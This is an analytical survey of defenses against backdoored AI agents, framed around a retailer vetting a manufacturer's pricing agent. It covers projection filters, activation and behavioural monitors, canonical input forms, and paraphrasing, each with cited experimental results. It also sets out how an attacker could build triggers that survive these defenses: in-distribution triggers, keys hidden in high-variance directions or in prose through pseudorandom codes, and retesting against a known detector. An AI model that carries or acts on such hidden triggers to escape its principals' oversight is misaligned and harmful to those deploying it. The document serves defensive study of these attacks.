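For example, suppose the pricing agent observes two rivals that always charge the same price. On a graph of one price against the other, every ordinary observation lies on the diagonal. The manufacturer's trigger raises one price by 1 and lowers the other by 1, turning (11, 11) into (12, 10). Projection moves this point back to the nearest point on the diagonal, (11, 11), so the agent never receives the trigger.

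The filter removes the whole trigger because the trigger is perpendicular to the diagonal. If the trigger had raised both prices by 1, the filter would have let it through. Bharti and colleagues therefore assume the attacker can add triggers only in the discarded directions. The attacker may adapt the trigger to everything that has happened so far, but the average size of the triggered observations must stay below a bound B. They also assume that the policy performs optimally without a trigger, that clean observations are statistically well behaved, and that the policy is smooth, meaning that a change of size r in the observation changes the action probabilities by at most L × r, for some constant L.

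Under these assumptions they prove that the filtered policy does nearly as well under attack as the best policy does without one. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much, then with high probability the total loss is at most

L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε,

where the λs are the variances of clean observations along the discarded directions. The term with the square root is the cost of throwing away real information, and it remains however much data the user collects. The ε comes from estimating the directions with limited data. The number of clean observations needed grows, as Bharti and colleagues summarise it, in proportion to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

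The bound is loose for agents that plan far ahead. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound therefore rules out the filtered policy losing all of its reward only if L times the square root is below 0.01.

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent received 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed one byte from its usual value of zero to 255. The backdoored agent then walked up to its opponent and let itself be beaten. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out tiles, the trigger was a 6 × 6-pixel square in a corner of the screen, which stopped the paddle from moving. In both games, the filter restored the agent's normal performance once it had enough clean observations. It needed at most two dozen in Boxing, and the Breakout tests used up to 36,864.

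Keeping too few directions deprives the agent of information it needs, while keeping too many lets the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues set the cutoff just before the point where the variation drops sharply. This kept 24 of 32 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout, so the filter removed little beyond directions that the games practically never use. The filtered observation is narrower but still far too large to test exhaustively, since even 24 directions with only 16 distinguishable values each can carry 96 bits.

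### Triggers made of ordinary features

A committer who expects such a filter can choose a trigger that the filter keeps. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tried this in Breakout with an in-distribution trigger, one made of features that also occur in ordinary inputs. The trigger was a missing tile. Tiles often vanish in Breakout, so their pixels vary a lot and the filter has to keep them, but the game's rules almost never produce this particular gap.

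The filter removed a plain white square as before, but it did not remove the missing tile, and the agent's performance did not recover. Using more clean observations didn't help, and changing the number of directions kept helped only slightly, above 25,000. The replication may not be exact, since Vyas and colleagues describe the original square as 3 × 3 pixels. They also report that the filter took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

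A missing tile gets through because the filter works from how pairs of pixels vary together, so it can't represent a rule such as "this tile can't be missing while those around it are still there". In the pricing example, stock level 11 and a rival price ending in 7 are both ordinary, so projection would mostly preserve a trigger that combines them.

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how the filter's success depends on the direction of the trigger. They studied programs that control mobile phone networks. Operators increasingly obtain these programs from outside vendors. The program they tested received 160 numbers (eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rates, at each of 20 time steps), and the filter kept 20 directions. The researchers planted backdoors with four published attack methods, named in the table below. The triggers made the measurements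 look worse than they were.

When Uddin and colleagues confined the trigger to the discarded directions, the filter recovered 100% of the lost performance for all four attacks, both with 2,048 clean samples and with only eight. The test was easy, because they had constructed the trigger by deleting every part that the filter would have kept. But the result does show that the program could work normally with an eighth of the original directions.

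They then used the full trigger, including the part inside the retained directions:

| Attack method | Share of the trigger in the discarded directions | Lost performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |

So even when two thirds of the trigger lay in the discarded directions, the filter recovered less than a quarter of the loss. The retailer can't calculate how much of a trigger lies in those directions if it has never seen the trigger, so it wouldn't know which row of the table applied.

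The clean samples used to set up the filter must be free of the trigger. When 10% of them contained the full trigger, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned to treat the trigger as ordinary variation. The manufacturer trades in the market all the time, so it could plant its trigger in the data the retailer uses to set up the filter.

Uddin and colleagues got much better results with an autoencoder trained only on clean observations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each observation into a few numbers (here 24) and then reconstructs it. Unlike a projection, it can learn curved relationships between the measurements, so it can correct an observation in which each measurement is ordinary but the combination is not. It recovered 94.7% to 100% of the loss for each of the four attacks. It would presumably do worse against a trigger that looks ordinary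 as a whole, because it learns to reproduce ordinary observations.

### Watching for triggers instead of removing them

The retailer could also leave the observations unchanged and try to detect triggers in them. An obvious test, distance from the safe subspace, detected the full triggers in *ORAN-DEFEND* little better than guessing. For TrojDRL, triggered observations even tended to lie closer to the subspace than clean ones.

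Vyas and colleagues monitored the network's internal activity instead. They trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding squares of lava, with a backdoor that activated when the lava formed a cross. They then fitted simple classifiers to the activity of 64 of the network's units over 10,000 clean episodes, and raised an alarm when the activity looked unusual. The classifiers detected up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. The retailer has the weights, so it could do the same and switch to a fixed safe price after an alarm. But a manufacturer that needs to break its promise only once may accept a 92% risk of failure if it has little to lose.

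*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) doesn't need the network's weights. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, to 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour recorded in a clean environment. The uncertainty is high when a situation and the agent's response to it are unlike anything in the recorded data, and *PolicyGuard* treats high uncertainty as a sign of a trigger.

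The model needs whole episodes, but the alarm has to come before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore complete the unfinished episode with endings from recorded episodes, repeat this many times, and average the middle half of the resulting uncertainties. They measure performance by the probability that a triggered step scores higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. *PolicyGuard* averaged 0.856 for triggers placed in the observation and 0.859 for triggers made by another player's moves.

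One test in *PolicyGuard* comes close to a deliberately built escape clause. The backdoor is an if-statement, rather than trained behavior, and switches to a separate bad policy when the trigger appears. Several detectors designed for trained backdoors did no better than guessing on this test, but *PolicyGuard* scored 0.868 and 0.878. It checks the agent's action as well as the observation, so it can detect a strange response even if the observation looks normal. This would help the retailer mainly when the promise is vague, since the retailer can see for itself when the shop undercuts it.

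These scores still leave many errors. Against Q-Incept, Guo and Huang caught 75% of the triggered steps in the game Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. An agent that sets prices hourly would cause two or three false alarms a day at that rate.

### What a cryptographic key would change

None of these experiments used a cryptographic key. The triggers were things like a white square, a missing tile or a set of poor signal readings, so the results provide little evidence about how well filters and detectors would work against a keyed trigger.

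A committer that can predict a fixed projection should be able to choose a key that survives it, because projecting an observation that already lies in the safe subspace doesn't change it. The manufacturer can therefore encode the key in large steps along directions in which the market varies a lot, and build the network to respond to it there. It knows the market at least as well as the retailer does, so it can estimate these directions. It still has to make the market take the right values, which may be hard if it can't influence most of the numbers.

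A careless committer's backdoor would fail more often than the experiments suggest. A network trained to react to a white square will often react to a blurred one too, but a signature with a single wrong bit is invalid. If the manufacturer hides the signature in the last digits of order volumes, projection will usually destroy the signature, because recalculating each number as a mixture of the others changes those digits.

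Bharti and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here because a signature check isn't smooth in any useful sense. If changing one number by a millionth can reverse the decision, L is at least 2 million. With γ = 0.99, the bound then exceeds the largest possible reward unless the information the filter discards has a typical size below 5 × 10^−9.

Monitoring the network's units might work better against some keyed backdoors than others. In the signature construction, the part that indicates a valid signature has the same output on every input until someone first activates the backdoor, so a monitor that covers it could flag that activation immediately. With random Fourier features, the key reverses the sign of every hidden unit but keeps each unit within its ordinary range, which leaves less for a monitor to detect.

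The manufacturer has a copy of the network, so if it also knows the detector, it can keep making new signatures and testing the activated inputs in private until one passes. If a detector catches 92% of activated inputs and its misses are spread at random, this takes about a dozen attempts on average. The retailer would at least have to keep the detector secret.

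## Putting inputs into a canonical form

A rule for rewriting inputs, unlike a detector, can be public as long as it leaves the manufacturer too few choices to encode its key. For example, "Stock: 1,200 units" and "stock 1200" give the pricing agent the same information, so a manufacturer that can pick between them can encode one bit of its key in the choice. If the retailer always passes on "1200" instead, the manufacturer loses that bit.

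### The guarantee

Suppose the retailer sorts all possible inputs into classes, putting two inputs in the same class if they mean the same thing for the purposes of the promise. Write x ~ y if x and y are in the same class. A canonical form is a map c with two properties:

- c(x) ~ x, so rewriting an input doesn't change its meaning.
- If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y), so each class has a single representative.

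Let f be the network, with or without an escape clause, and suppose the retailer feeds it c(x) instead of x. If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y), so f(c(x)) = f(c(y)). The network gives the same output for every member of an equivalence class, so a key hidden in the choice of member has no effect.

This proof uses no facts about f and no cryptographic assumptions. It holds even if the manufacturer knows c and has unlimited computing power. Encoding the key with an error-correcting code wouldn't help either, since such a code can only recover a message if part of it survives.

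The manufacturer can still choose the class. If it can produce inputs from K classes with M members each, it starts with log₂ K + log₂ M bits of choice. The canonical form removes log₂ M bits and leaves log₂ K. The manufacturer can compute c too, so it can sign the canonical version of the market data and try to encode the signature in its choice of class. The retailer therefore has to make K small as well.

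### A street address and a loan amount

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is the way an address is written. The US tax authority, the IRS, buys a network from a company called Eve to screen tax filings, and human auditors look only at the filings it flags. Like Snoogle in the loan example, Eve then sells a service, telling tax evaders how to write their address so that the network approves their filing. They might write "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street".

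The IRS could look up each address in a postal register and give the network only the register's number for the building. Every spelling of an address would then produce the same input.

One address can encode only a few bits of a key. With three ways to write "East", two to write "64th" and four to write "Street", there are 24 spellings, or 4.6 bits. A tax evader who could query the network would try them all. A 128-bit key would need 28 such addresses, so Eve would have to use other text in the filing. The IRS would then have to standardise that text too.

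The example also includes a backdoor that a canonical form doesn't affect. Eve can give the network a secret whitelist of people whose filings it always approves. The trigger is then the taxpayer's identity, which the canonical form is supposed to preserve, and the people on the list don't have to change anything in their filings. To stop this, the IRS would have to withhold everything that identifies the taxpayer. (*Oblivious Defense* also uses the word "canonicalization", but for a property of the repaired model's answers.)

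The obvious way to put numbers into a canonical form is to round them. In the 2022 loan example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger can be in the last digits of the requested amount. If customers can ask for any whole number of dollars up to a million, the amount carries about 20 bits, and rounding to the nearest thousand leaves about 10. A customer who needs roughly $250,000 has fewer usable bits in practice. If they are willing to move by up to $5,000 either way, they can choose among 10,001 amounts (13.3 bits) without rounding and 11 amounts (3.5 bits) with it.

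Rounding doesn't quite fit the definition, because "close enough" doesn't divide amounts into classes. A loan of $250,000 is practically the same as one of $250,400, which is practically the same as one of $250,800, and continuing like this would put every amount in one class. Rounding therefore has to separate some amounts that are practically the same. For example, $250,499 becomes $250,000, while $250,500 becomes $251,000. A customer near such a boundary can choose between two classes by changing the amount by a dollar. Only about 1% of amounts lie within $5 of a boundary, so this hardly matters for a single number. But if an input contained 100,000 numbers spread just as evenly, about 1,000 of them would be that close to a boundary, and the customer could still encode one bit in each by changing it slightly.

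Kalavasis and colleagues write each input number in binary and explicitly reserve the trailing bits for the key, which consists of a fixed secret seed and a signature on the leading bits. The counterparty can erase the whole key by cutting off the trailing bits.

A committer that expects this can move the key to higher bits, but then it has to change the input more. Suppose the input has 100 numbers of 32 bits each, and the key has a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature, so it takes up seven bits of each number. Putting the key in the last seven bits changes each number by less than 0.000003% of its range. If the counterparty keeps only the first ten bits, the key has to go into bits four to ten, where it can change a number by almost 12.5% of its range. An applicant would have trouble explaining a change that large in their salary as rounding.

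### Wardens that rewrite messages

The warden in Simmons's prison puzzle reads letters but doesn't change them. Security researchers call this a passive warden, and they call a warden that alters messages an active warden. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built an active warden for internet traffic, and knew of no other published implementation at the time. They introduced the idea of minimal requisite fidelity, a level of precision high enough for a message's legitimate users but low enough to destroy anything hidden in it. For the retailer, that might mean rounding each stock level to one of 16 values.

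How well this works depends on whether exact rules define what the data mean. Internet packets have such rules because the protocol specifies each field's purpose, so the warden can tell which details no honest receiver needs. Fisk and colleagues claim high assurance that a warden can eliminate certain hidden channels in such data. Images have no such rules, and the warden can degrade them only as far as human viewers will tolerate. Most market data are more like packets, since a stock level has a definite meaning.

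The retailer would also have to send every input to the pricing agent through its canonicalizer (the program that computes c), because any field that bypasses it would keep all the bits an attacker could use to activate the backdoor. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) described a similar model, in which all network traffic passes through active wardens.

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) uses rewriting to address a related problem. A monitor watches incoming traffic for attacks, but an attacker can send packets that the monitor interprets differently from the target computer. The paper's "traffic normalizer" removes such ambiguities by rewriting packets before the monitor sees them. It processed 100,000 packets a second in an in-memory test, so speed shouldn't be a problem for an agent that gets new data once an hour.

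Handley and colleagues work through the packet header field by field and ask what each change would disrupt. Changing the padding disrupts nothing because the protocol requires receivers to ignore it. The time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet can pass through, is harder to normalize. If the value is low, the monitor can't be sure that the packet will reach its destination. The normalizer can raise the value, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low values. The original packets were legal, so the change harms honest users. In the section *Normalization Tradeoffs*, Handley and colleagues leave such decisions to each site.

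A warden with an incomplete set of rules is also vulnerable to senders who adapt. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) points out that a sender and receiver who work out how the warden changes traffic can adjust their hiding method. One response is to switch between rules at random. According to *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021), this interferes significantly with hidden communication, but the sender and receiver can still detect the strategy because the warden has a limited number of rules. The retailer handles so little data that it can apply all its rules every time instead of switching, but hiding methods that its rules don't cover could still get through.

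*Normalization Tradeoffs* also warns that little can stop hidden communication between two computers if an attacker controls both. A dishonest manufacturer is in a similar position, since it built the network and writes part of the input. The retailer can only limit how many different inputs get through.

### Text and images

In Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, the letter é can be written as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two forms look the same on screen, but software receives different numbers. A text with 128 accented letters can therefore carry a 128-bit password without any visible change.

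Unicode normalization closes this channel by always choosing the same version. Its broader "compatibility" forms also replace variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. But they don't merge the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, which looks the same in most fonts, or delete zero-width spaces, which are invisible. If the agent reads customers' emails, the retailer needs extra rules for both.

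Kalavasis and colleagues suggest typos as another way to hide a key in text, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a common typo for 1. A random 128-bit key would need about 64 typos in 128 words, which would look very odd. A longer text can encode the key with fewer typos. There are more than 2^128 ways to choose 19 words out of 1,000, so the positions of 19 typos in a 1,000-word text are enough.

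One proposed defense is to correct typos in the input with another language model, though its proposers expect that modified attacks could bypass it. A spelling corrector produces a canonical form only for the mistakes it recognizes. It may miss a typo that is also a real word, such as "form" for "from", and it doesn't remove the choice between synonyms such as "begin" and "start".

The retailer could re-save each image as a JPEG at a fixed quality. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. This usually destroys a key hidden in the lowest bits of the pixels. But a committer that knows the quality setting can hide the key in the rounded amounts instead. Re-saving the image at the same setting then changes very little, and the committer can check beforehand that the key survives.

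An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 784 blocks. If the committer can either change one coefficient in each block by one step or leave it alone, it can encode 784 bits, which is more than a signature needs. A lower quality setting makes each step larger and easier to see, but doesn't change the number of blocks.

### Fields that can't be rounded

Rounding doesn't work for a customer number, because the rounded number would belong to someone else. If the manufacturer can choose the 32-bit customer number on each of 20 orders, it controls 640 bits.

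If the agent only needs to know which orders came from the same customer, the retailer can renumber the customers 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of appearance. Only the grouping of the orders is left, and 20 orders can be grouped in about 5 × 10^13 ways, or 46 bits. If the sequence of orders doesn't matter either, the retailer can list just how many orders each customer placed, from most to fewest. That leaves 627 possibilities, or 9.3 bits. Renumbering doesn't work if the agent has to recognise a particular customer, for instance to honour a contract.

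A canonical form also has to cover how the data arrive. Suppose the manufacturer can send its hourly stock report at any minute of the hour, and the network sees the minute. Choosing the minute lets the manufacturer send 5.9 bits an hour, more than the 4 bits in the rounded stock level. The retailer can prevent this by reading the stock level at a fixed time. It should also put the fields in a fixed order and make every input the same length, since length can serve as a trigger too.

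The manufacturer and the retailer may disagree about which inputs to treat as equivalent. The retailer wants large classes, because they leave fewer bits that could carry a backdoor trigger. But the agent must give the same answer to every input in a class, even if different answers would be better, so an honest manufacturer wants small classes.

Large classes can also lead the agent to break the promise. If the retailer charges $10.40 and the canonicalizer rounds this to $10, the agent may set the shop's price at $10 and undercut the retailer by mistake. Rounding the retailer's price up would avoid this but make the shop's price slightly higher.

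The retailer could estimate how much rounding matters by running the network on past market data with and without it and counting how often the price changes. But a dishonest manufacturer could train the network to react to the last digits unnecessarily, so that rounding appears harmful. Agreeing on the canonical form before training would be better. An honest manufacturer could then train the network on canonical inputs and would have no reason to complain about the missing digits later.

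### Mistakes in the canonicalizer

A canonicalizer can wrongly merge inputs with different meanings, or it can fail to merge inputs with the same meaning, which leaves bits that can carry the key. The order of its steps can cause the second error. Suppose it removes ordinary spaces from the end of a text and then applies compatibility normalization, which turns non-breaking spaces into ordinary ones. A text that ended in five non-breaking spaces now ends in five ordinary spaces, so the manufacturer can send a number by choosing how many non-breaking spaces to add.

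The retailer can catch this mistake by running the canonicalizer twice. A correct one satisfies c(c(x)) = c(x), but here the second run deletes the spaces. But a canonicalizer that ignores zero-width spaces would also pass this test, because neither run would change them.

Writing a new input is safer than cleaning up the old one. The retailer's program can read the stock report, choose one of the 16 steps, and write only the number of that step into a blank form. Even if the program misreads the report, it can only produce 16 different outputs, so the manufacturer gets at most 4 bits from this field. A misreading can still give the agent the wrong stock level.

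The program also needs a rule for reports it can't read. Passing them on unchanged would bring back all the bits the canonical form removed. *Normalization Tradeoffs* describes failing closed, in which the normalizer blocks traffic it can't handle, and warns that an attacker may exploit this to cut off legitimate connections. If the retailer rejects unreadable reports and uses a fixed price for that hour, the manufacturer can trigger that price whenever it likes by sending nonsense. The retailer should therefore choose a fallback price that doesn't undercut its own, and count "unreadable" as a seventeenth possible value.

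## Paraphrasing text before the network reads it

Suppose the pricing agent is a language model that also reads emails from bulk buyers, and the manufacturer can send such emails under other names. Unlike stock reports, these emails often don't fit into a form. The retailer can't list everything an email might mean, so it can't write a program that gives each meaning one standard wording. It could instead have a second language model paraphrase every email and let the agent read only the paraphrase.

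Paraphrasing is looser than putting text into a canonical form. A canonical form would turn the emails "Could you ship 40 cases by Friday?" and "Please get 40 cases to us by Friday" into the same text. A paraphraser might turn the first into "We need 40 cases by Friday" and the second into "Please deliver 40 cases by the end of the week." The agent still receives two different texts, so the manufacturer's choice of wording can still carry information. The second paraphrase also changes the meaning slightly, since "the end of the week" could mean Sunday. Because language models usually pick their words partly at random, the same email may also be paraphrased differently the next time.

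The proof for canonical forms applies only if inputs with the same meaning are converted to identical text, so it doesn't cover paraphrasing. How much of a key survives depends on the paraphraser and on how the manufacturer hid the key.

### Experiments with learned triggers

Researchers have tested paraphrasing against backdoors that a network learned from poisoned data. The attacker adds training texts with a trigger and the wrong label, so the network learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. None of these triggers is cryptographic. A typical one is the meaningless word "cf", which anyone who knows about it can type.

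*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2023) uses paraphrasing to detect triggers. The method runs a classifier on each text and on ChatGPT's paraphrase of it, and flags the text if the classifier's answer changes. For example, a backdoored classifier rated a hostile film review as positive because it contained the trigger "cf". The paraphrase left out "cf", so the rating became negative and the method flagged the review.

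Simply asking ChatGPT to paraphrase didn't work well, because it swapped a few words for synonyms and left the triggers in place, whether they were inserted words, sentence structures or the style of the Bible. Yan and colleagues therefore searched for better instructions by repeatedly altering the most successful ones. An instruction to sound like a gossiping schoolgirl removed the biblical style.

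They scored the instructions without knowing the real trigger by using a tool to search for words that make the network misbehave, then checking which instructions removed those words. This method would fail against a keyed trigger, because no feasible search can find one.

In Yan and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing changed the network's answer on 90% of triggered texts for a word trigger in film reviews, 88% for a style trigger and 66% for a syntax trigger. These are also the shares of triggered texts they caught. Across 24 other networks with characters, words or phrases as triggers, the share ranged from 67% to 96%. Paraphrasing also changed the answer on some clean texts, roughly 3% to 9% for the word, style and syntax triggers if the test sets were half clean and half triggered.

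In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite every text before the classifier read it, without trying to detect which texts were suspicious. They tested two triggers, the word "cf" and a biblical style. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, an overlapping team, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), had GPT-4o rewrite each text in three ways, by paraphrasing it, summarising it, and translating it into another language and back. The classifier labelled all three versions, and they used the majority label. They also tested three other triggers, a sentence about watching a 3D movie, a poetic style and an unusual sentence structure.

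The table shows some of the results for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that the researchers trained as classifiers. Attack success is the share of triggered texts for which the model gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

| Study | Trigger | Texts and classifier | Attack success | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, *Text Laundering* | Word | News, BERT | 100% → 2.7% | 94.5% → 91.2% |
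| Same | Word | Film reviews, BERT | 100% → 11.8% | 94.7% → 91.8% |
| Same | Style | Film reviews, BERT | 86.7% → 50.3% | 87.4% → 85.4% |
| Same | Style | Film reviews, RoBERTa | 91.1% → 63.6% | 93.2% → 82.5% |
| Same | Style | Tweets, RoBERTa | 99.5% → 33.8% | 90.1% → 89.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, *Reformulation* | Word | Film reviews, BERT | 100% → 12.3% | 91.0% → 92.4% |
| Same | Sentence | Film reviews, BERT | 100% → 13.7% | 91.3% → 94.6% |
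| Same | Style | Film reviews, BERT | 78.7% → 23.5% | 88.8% → 92.4% |
| Same | Syntax | Film reviews, BERT | 87.4% → 43.7% | 86.6% → 88.5% |

Paraphrasing works best on triggers that add something to the text. The word "cf" has no meaning to preserve, so the paraphraser drops it. Attack success rates on film reviews remain at about 12%, but they probably include ordinary mistakes, since the classifiers also get 5% to 8% of clean reviews wrong after paraphrasing. A trigger based on style or sentence structure is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. *Text Laundering* attributes its weakest results to the film reviews being mostly sentence fragments, which give the paraphraser little room to change the style.

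The accuracy gains in the 2025 study are less impressive than they look, because they seem to amount to only four to ten reviews. Every percentage in its table corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 277, which suggests that the test set had 277 reviews. Rewriting still seems to have done little harm to these classifiers, but they only had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. An agent that sets prices has to get quantities and dates right, and neither study measured that.

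The retailer wouldn't need a large model for the rewriting. Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small model that runs on local hardware, to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites. When GPT-2 rewrote the inputs, the attack success rate was 12.6% for the word trigger, 16.6% for the sentence trigger, 35.4% for the style trigger and 48.0% for the syntax trigger. Rewriting also helped against ordinary adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. One attack that swaps words for synonyms had cut a news classifier's accuracy to 4.7%, and GPT-4o's rewrites raised it to 79.1%.

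These results may understate or overstate how well paraphrasing blocks keyed triggers. As with the filters for observations, a carelessly designed keyed backdoor should fail more often than the attacks in the table, because a signature tolerates no errors. But *Text Laundering* and the 2025 study tested standard published attacks that were not designed to survive rewriting, and a manufacturer that expects a paraphraser would design its trigger to survive one. The paraphrasing models are also several generations old, and current models may rewrite more thoroughly and preserve the meaning better.

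### Hiding a key in ordinary prose

The language-model backdoor in Kalavasis and colleagues uses a steganographic function, which hides a message in a text. It is a pair of algorithms. One takes a text x and a string of bits m and returns an altered text σ(x, m), and the other recovers m from that text:

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m.

The network applies σ⁻¹ to everything it reads. If the result is the manufacturer's secret seed, the network switches to a malicious model. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable σ exists and use typos only as an illustration. Their construction for text hides a fixed seed with no signature, so anyone who learned to read and write the hidden message could reuse the seed. They leave making the construction non-replicable to future work.

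The equation only requires the network to recover the message from the exact text that the manufacturer wrote. A function can therefore satisfy the definition and still fail when someone paraphrases the text or just corrects a typo. Kalavasis and colleagues expect modified attacks to get around such corrections. One possible modification is to hide the key with enough redundancy to survive some editing.

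Redundancy normally leaves a pattern that a statistical test could find, for example if the manufacturer repeats each hidden bit five times. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes in which only the holder of a secret key can detect the pattern.

In their main construction, the key is a long list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions where a codeword should contain an even number of ones. An unrelated string passes about half of the checks by chance, while a codeword passes noticeably more, even with errors in it. For illustration, suppose each check covers five positions and random errors have flipped 20% of the bits. A check still passes if an even number of its five bits have flipped, which has probability

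½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.539.

Out of 10,000 checks, the damaged codeword passes about 5,390 and an unrelated string about 5,000, give or take 50. The key holder can easily tell them apart. Without the list of checks, any number of codewords look like random bits, provided that certain problems about noisy linear equations are as hard as cryptographers believe. (In the real construction the checks have to cover more positions as the text gets longer, or an attacker could find them by trying every small set.)

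The manufacturer puts a codeword into an email by having a language model write the email. The model normally uses random numbers to choose each word, and the manufacturer replaces these with the bits of the codeword. Each word is then more likely to encode its intended bit than the opposite one. The email reads normally, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the model's usual output.

Christ and Gunn prove that a yes-or-no signal of this kind survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half. If the text also has few repeated words, the signal survives random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. They can also hide longer messages, such as a signature, but their theorem for those covers only substitutions. In every case the text must have enough entropy, meaning that the model had enough real choices between words, and an email that says "Yes, thanks" has almost none.

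A rate below one half may sound like an easy limit for a paraphraser to exceed, but it isn't. Suppose the manufacturer hides one bit in each word, and the paraphraser replaces some words without regard to the hidden bits. Half of the new words will carry the right bit by luck. Replacing 80% of the words therefore makes only 40% of the bits wrong. If p is the share of wrong bits, each word can still carry at most

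1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, by Shannon's formula for a channel that flips bits at random. This gives the shortest text that could deliver a key:

| Words replaced | Bits wrong | Words needed for a 128-bit password | Words needed for a 512-bit signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 241 | 964 |
| 50% | 25% | 678 | 2,713 |
| 80% | 40% | 4,406 | 17,625 |
| 90% | 45% | 17,715 | 70,860 |
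| 100% | 50% | Impossible | Impossible |

Real codes need more text than this, but the manufacturer could need less if it hid more than one bit in some words. At 200 words an email, a password that has to survive the replacement of 80% of the words takes at least 23 emails. This is a problem for the retailer only if the agent keeps that many emails in memory.

Christ and Gunn designed their codes for watermarks and secret messages, where the recipient can keep the decoding key private. The manufacturer can't easily do this, because the decoder has to be inside the network and the retailer has the weights. If the retailer found the parity checks there, it could test every email for the signal and also produce the signal itself. The manufacturer could hide the checks with obfuscation, or it could use the code to carry a signature, which the retailer couldn't forge even with the checks. The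 signature would have to cover something that the paraphraser leaves alone, such as a date, because the paraphraser changes the manufacturer's wording before it reaches the network.

### Erasing a signal with many small edits

A different line of research supports the retailer. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark from AI-written text without making the text worse. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know the watermarking scheme. The retailer would be in the attacker's position, with the manufacturer's hidden signal as the watermark.

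The method needs two tools. A quality oracle scores how well a text answers a given prompt. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change, for example by deleting a few words and having a weak language model fill the gap. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the watermarked text.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original text, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
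4. Repeat this many times.

The result is a random walk through the good answers to the prompt. A useful detector must rarely fire on text written without the key, so only a small share of the good answers can count as watermarked. After enough steps, the walk's endpoint barely depends on its starting text, so it is unlikely to be a watermarked answer. If a backdoor trigger fires on only one text in 2^128, the walk is even less likely to end on a text that activates it.

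Zhang and colleagues tried this on three published watermarks, in news articles completed by the model Llama 2. They measured each watermark by its z-score, the number of standard deviations its signal is above chance. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three final averages are below 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4 compared the edited articles with the originals on a scale from −1 (the original is much better) to +1, and the average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09. None of the three watermarks used Christ and Gunn's codes, but the theorem would cover those too.

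*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) revisits the theorem, and its version of the proof requires the network of possible edits to be irreducible and aperiodic at every quality level above some minimum. Irreducible means that small edits can lead from any sufficiently good text to any other. Aperiodic means that the walk doesn't cycle through groups of texts at fixed intervals. The walk also has to run until its position hardly depends on the starting text, and the retailer can't work out from the theorem alone how many edits that takes for an email.

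### How much of the text may change

The two results are compatible. Christ and Gunn limit how much of the text changes. Zhang and colleagues set no such limit and explicitly exclude watermarks that only need to survive limited edits.

A paraphraser merges sentences, adds words and moves clauses around rather than flipping bits at random positions, so the network may no longer be able to match each word to the bit it carries. Christ and Gunn's theorems don't cover insertions or reordering, so they give the manufacturer no guarantee against a free paraphrase, though the signal may still survive one. A light paraphrase that only swaps synonyms, like ChatGPT's response to the plain request in *ParaFuzz*, is close to the random substitutions that Christ and Gunn's codes can survive.

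The retailer can't simply apply the other theorem either, because it guarantees that the edited text keeps its quality, and the retailer needs the text to keep its meaning. Someone removing a watermark from a student's essay can accept a different essay that would get the same grade, but the retailer can't let an order for 40 cases by Friday become an equally well-written order for 60 cases by Monday. Zhang and colleagues stress that their edits don't preserve meaning, and that this makes their attack less limited than paraphrasing.

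Suppose the retailer replaces the quality check with a check that the edited email still means the same as the original. If the walk can reach every text with that meaning and runs long enough, any two emails with the same meaning produce the same distribution of final texts, so the clause is equally likely to fire on either. This is a randomised version of a canonical form, and it defeats every way of hiding a key in the wording, including error-correcting codes.

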